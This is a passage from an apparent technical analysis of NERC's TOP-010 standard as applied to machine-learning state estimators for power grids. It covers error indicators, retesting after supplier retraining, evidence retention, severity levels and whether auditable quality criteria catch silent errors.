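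Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes 21 independent cases. All the buses came from one network at one moment, and a low voltage at one bus often means low voltages further along the same line. Dziho lists the single snapshot among the example's limitations, along with its artificial voltage thresholds and lack of contingencies. Texas RE used the example only for teaching and says it is not developing or operating any such model.

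Operators should also ask for the four raw counts, so that they can quickly correct mislabelled rates. The presentation calls 76.2 per cent the "missed event rate", but that is the share of events the classifier caught, and it missed 23.8 per cent. The presentation also gives the "false alarm rate" as 88.9 per cent, which is actually the share of warnings that were correct.

### Retesting after a version change

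Retraining can make a tool more accurate but its indicator less useful. Suppose the old version was wrong in ten of 10,000 archived cases and the indicator flagged nine of them, leaving one error unflagged. The new version is wrong in only six cases, but the indicator flags three of them, leaving three unflagged. This can happen because the new version makes its errors under different conditions, or because its internal features have changed and the old threshold no longer fits the scores. A supplier that reports only accuracy would present this update as an improvement.

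Small tests cannot show which version is better. If a new version of the Texas RE classifier found 18 of the 21 buses instead of 16, it might have found three that the old version missed and missed one that the old version found. If the two versions were equally good, there would be a 62.5 per cent chance of four such differences splitting three to one or more unevenly.

During drafting, ERCOT argued that monitoring capabilities are "not subject to frequent change" and so probably need no further assessment after an operator's initial certification. NERC replied that certification alone would not ensure that operators maintain those capabilities. ERCOT's argument is much weaker for a model that its supplier retrains every month, because the model changes frequently.

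The operator may not know that the model has changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's post from September 2026, warns that a supplier's model update can alter the recommendation on an operator's screen without going through the utility's change process. It adds that the update may not change the configuration baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, NERC's cybersecurity standard on configuration changes. The post gives no example from a utility, and the firm sells advice on this subject, but this could plausibly happen with any tool that the supplier hosts or updates remotely.

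Engineers can detect unannounced changes by running a fixed set of inputs every night and comparing the outputs with stored ones. If the model normally gives the same output for the same input, any difference beyond rounding means something has changed. The software should also record the model version with every result so engineers can match an error to the version that made it.

Regulatory guidance supports bringing these updates into the formal process. Ross and Hunter (2020) write in *Get Control of Yourself*, a column for the regional body ReliabilityFirst, that an organisation's change management must include its Real-time Assessment process. FERC and ERO Enterprise also made awareness of changes and upgrades to the energy management system one of the five areas for recommendations in their review of nine control rooms.

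A month of parallel running after every update is impractical if the model retrains each night. Software can repeat the replays and planted faults automatically between updates, and the operator can reserve parallel runs for larger changes, such as a new type of model or a new data source. The operator should keep some replay cases secret from the supplier, as with test alarms.

### The records that TOP-010 requires

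For R1 to R3, NERC expects as evidence both the written process or procedure and records showing that staff carried it out. These records can include dated operator logs, checklists, and voice recordings or transcripts. NERC's 2019 guidance on R3 also lists screenshots and archived logs from the energy management system. For R4, operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications can show that the alarm process monitor exists and notifies staff.

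Tacoma Power objected that R4 would make a utility prove a negative, because the utility could show that its monitor had never failed only by installing a second monitor to check the first. NERC replied by pointing to two forms of evidence: a system specification for the monitor, and logs of its notifications during any failures of the alarm processor. A utility whose processor has never failed could therefore pass with a specification alone. A log from a deliberate shutdown test, as described earlier for alarm monitors, is better evidence.

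| Evidence | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R4, except logs and recordings | Current and previous calendar year |
| Operator logs and voice recordings for R1, R2 and R4 | 90 days |
| R3 | Rolling 30 days |

If an auditor finds a breach, the operator must keep the related records until the remedy is complete and the auditor's organisation has approved it, or for the normal period if that is longer. Auditors can also ask for other evidence covering the whole time since the last audit, so an operator that deletes its R3 records after 30 days may struggle to show what it did two years ago.

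Texas RE opposed the 30-day retention period during drafting. It saw no basis for treating errors in analysis differently from errors in data, and proposed a year for both. NERC kept the 30 days to match the retention period for Real-time Assessments. Using the same period is convenient for compliance staff, but 30 days of evidence is poorly suited to studying rare errors.

In the earlier example, 30 days of records contain about nine wrong results, of which the indicator misses about one. If the tool were wrong once in 10,000 runs instead, a given month would have a 42 per cent chance of containing no wrong results. A silent error may also go undiscovered for several weeks, perhaps until a technician finds a miswired meter, and by then the operator may have deleted the inputs that engineers need to reproduce the error.

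Keeping the data longer takes little storage. If a tool takes 500 numerical inputs every five minutes, a year of inputs fills about 420 megabytes before compression. The operator should store the inputs with the output, the indicator's score, the model version, the network model and a note of what staff did. Several years of these records would also supply the cases for future replays.

### What the severity levels measure

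Each requirement has severity levels that grade how badly an operator has breached it. According to NERC's *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Justifications* (2015), the severity level and the risk factor help determine the initial penalty range. R1, R2 and R3 share one scale, based on the three required elements of criteria, indication and actions.

| Breach of R1, R2 or R3 | Severity |
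|---|---|
| The procedure lacks one of the three elements | Moderate |
| It lacks two | High |
| It lacks all three, or the operator did not implement a procedure | Severe |

The scale does not measure the quality of the criteria. A utility commits a moderate breach if it has no provision for displaying the result, even if its criteria are excellent, and no breach if it has a display but useless criteria. When Hydro One questioned the levels for R1, NERC confirmed that the levels depend on the three elements and not on the specific examples of criteria. The scale also has no level for a procedure that staff followed on most days but not all, so an auditor must decide whether the lapses count as a failure to implement it.

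### A compliant procedure that misses every silent error

Suppose a utility writes this R3 procedure for a learned state estimator. A result is good if it arrives within five minutes, contains a value for every bus and comes without an error message. The support engineer's screen shows a green light for a good result and a red light for any other. When the light turns red, the engineer restarts the software, and the control room uses its Reliability Coordinator's results until the light is green again.

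The procedure has criteria, an indication and actions. In the last 30 days, the indicator turned red three times in 8,640 runs, and the log shows a prompt restart each time. The utility can report that 99.97 per cent of its results were good, although about nine of those results were materially wrong. The procedure cannot detect these silent errors because, by definition, they pass all three criteria.

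An auditor could argue that criteria that cannot detect wrong answers do not "address the quality of analysis", as R3 requires. NERC's 2019 guidance supports this argument, because it says the requirement is meant to deal with tools that may be producing erroneous results. In its replies to the drafting comments, NERC also wrote that entities "must define appropriate criteria".

The final guidance in the standard is weaker than a draft, which said that the entity "must use appropriate quality criteria" for its analysis. Arizona Public Service asked NERC to present these criteria as examples only, and the adopted text lists what they "may include". A utility could tell an auditor that its own criteria are different examples.

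The *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, issued in April 2026 by AESO, Alberta's grid operator, covers the province's version of IRO-018, whose second requirement matches R3. It directs auditors to verify that the procedure includes criteria, indication and actions, and that the organisation has implemented it. No step requires them to check whether the criteria have ever detected an error. Auditors may use methods beyond those on the form, but one who followed only the listed steps could pass the green-light procedure.

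Ross and Hunter, the latter a principal technical auditor, say that audits now focus less on logs showing that an assessment took place every 30 minutes and more on how well an organisation chooses its criteria, checks its data and performs the analysis. They also advise organisations to record which contingencies they considered and left out, and why. Falling short of their advice is not in itself a breach.

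Published enforcement cases under TOP-010 are hard to find, and the nearest example comes from an older monitoring standard, TOP-006-1. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe how PRPA, a utility in the western United States, found that the scaling of some metering points stopped below the limit for its emergency alarm. An out-of-range alarm would therefore have sounded before the emergency one. Testing each metering point with a high reading would have exposed the fault. The regional body, WECC, imposed no penalty, partly because PRPA had reported the problem itself and this was its first violation of the standard.

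### The case for and against flexible wording

NERC mainly argued for leaving the criteria open because no single set would suit every system on the continent. Hydro One agreed, noting that engineers can tune a simple system to a small error but may need to allow a larger error in a complicated one. A committee of the large regional grid operators added that a standard naming particular tools in 2003 would have limited investment to those tools.

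Learned tools strengthen the case against making convergence a mandatory criterion in R3. Under such a rule, an operator with a single-pass estimator would have had to give up the tool or report a meaningless convergence figure. The present wording lets the operator use withheld meters, random sampling or a detector of unfamiliar inputs instead.

The opposing comments concerned what an auditor could check. ACES Power Marketing said that without minimum criteria there was not "enough information to make an objective determination for an auditor". Ameren reported that its staff had several opinions on what "quality" meant. Nebraska Public Power District wrote that "simply having the process does not result in increased reliability", and proposed that the standard identify quality thresholds that operators must maintain.

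FERC held that R1 and R2 go "beyond documentation", but its estimates in the same order suggest that the paperwork might take little time. FERC put the reporting burden for a Transmission Operator at 70 hours in the first year and 40 hours in each later year. Those figures exclude most of the engineering, but an operator that does only the paperwork can apparently finish it in about a week a year, far less than a serious test programme would take.

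Numerical thresholds would make audits more objective but not necessarily more useful. In its comments, Texas RE supported a proposal from NERC's 2008 task force that at least 99 per cent of the data exchanged between control centres carry a good quality code in 99 per cent of sampled periods each month. An auditor could check that easily. But a frozen meter whose readings still carry a good code would count towards the 99 per cent, so the rule would miss the same unflagged errors as the green light.

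A better rule would let operators choose their criteria but require them to show the results of testing those criteria on known errors. The auditor would see how many wrong results the indicator caught, how many it missed and which model version the engineers tested. The critics would get something objective to check, and operators would not have to use criteria designed for another kind of tool.

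Operators can adopt this rule themselves, because the standard already calls for evidence that they followed their written procedure. If the procedure requires them to plant 60 faults after every model change and withdraw the tool when the indicator misses more than three, an auditor can ask for the results. But a skipped test could then count as a breach, so as long as the standard leaves testing optional, a cautious compliance department has a reason to keep it out of the procedure.
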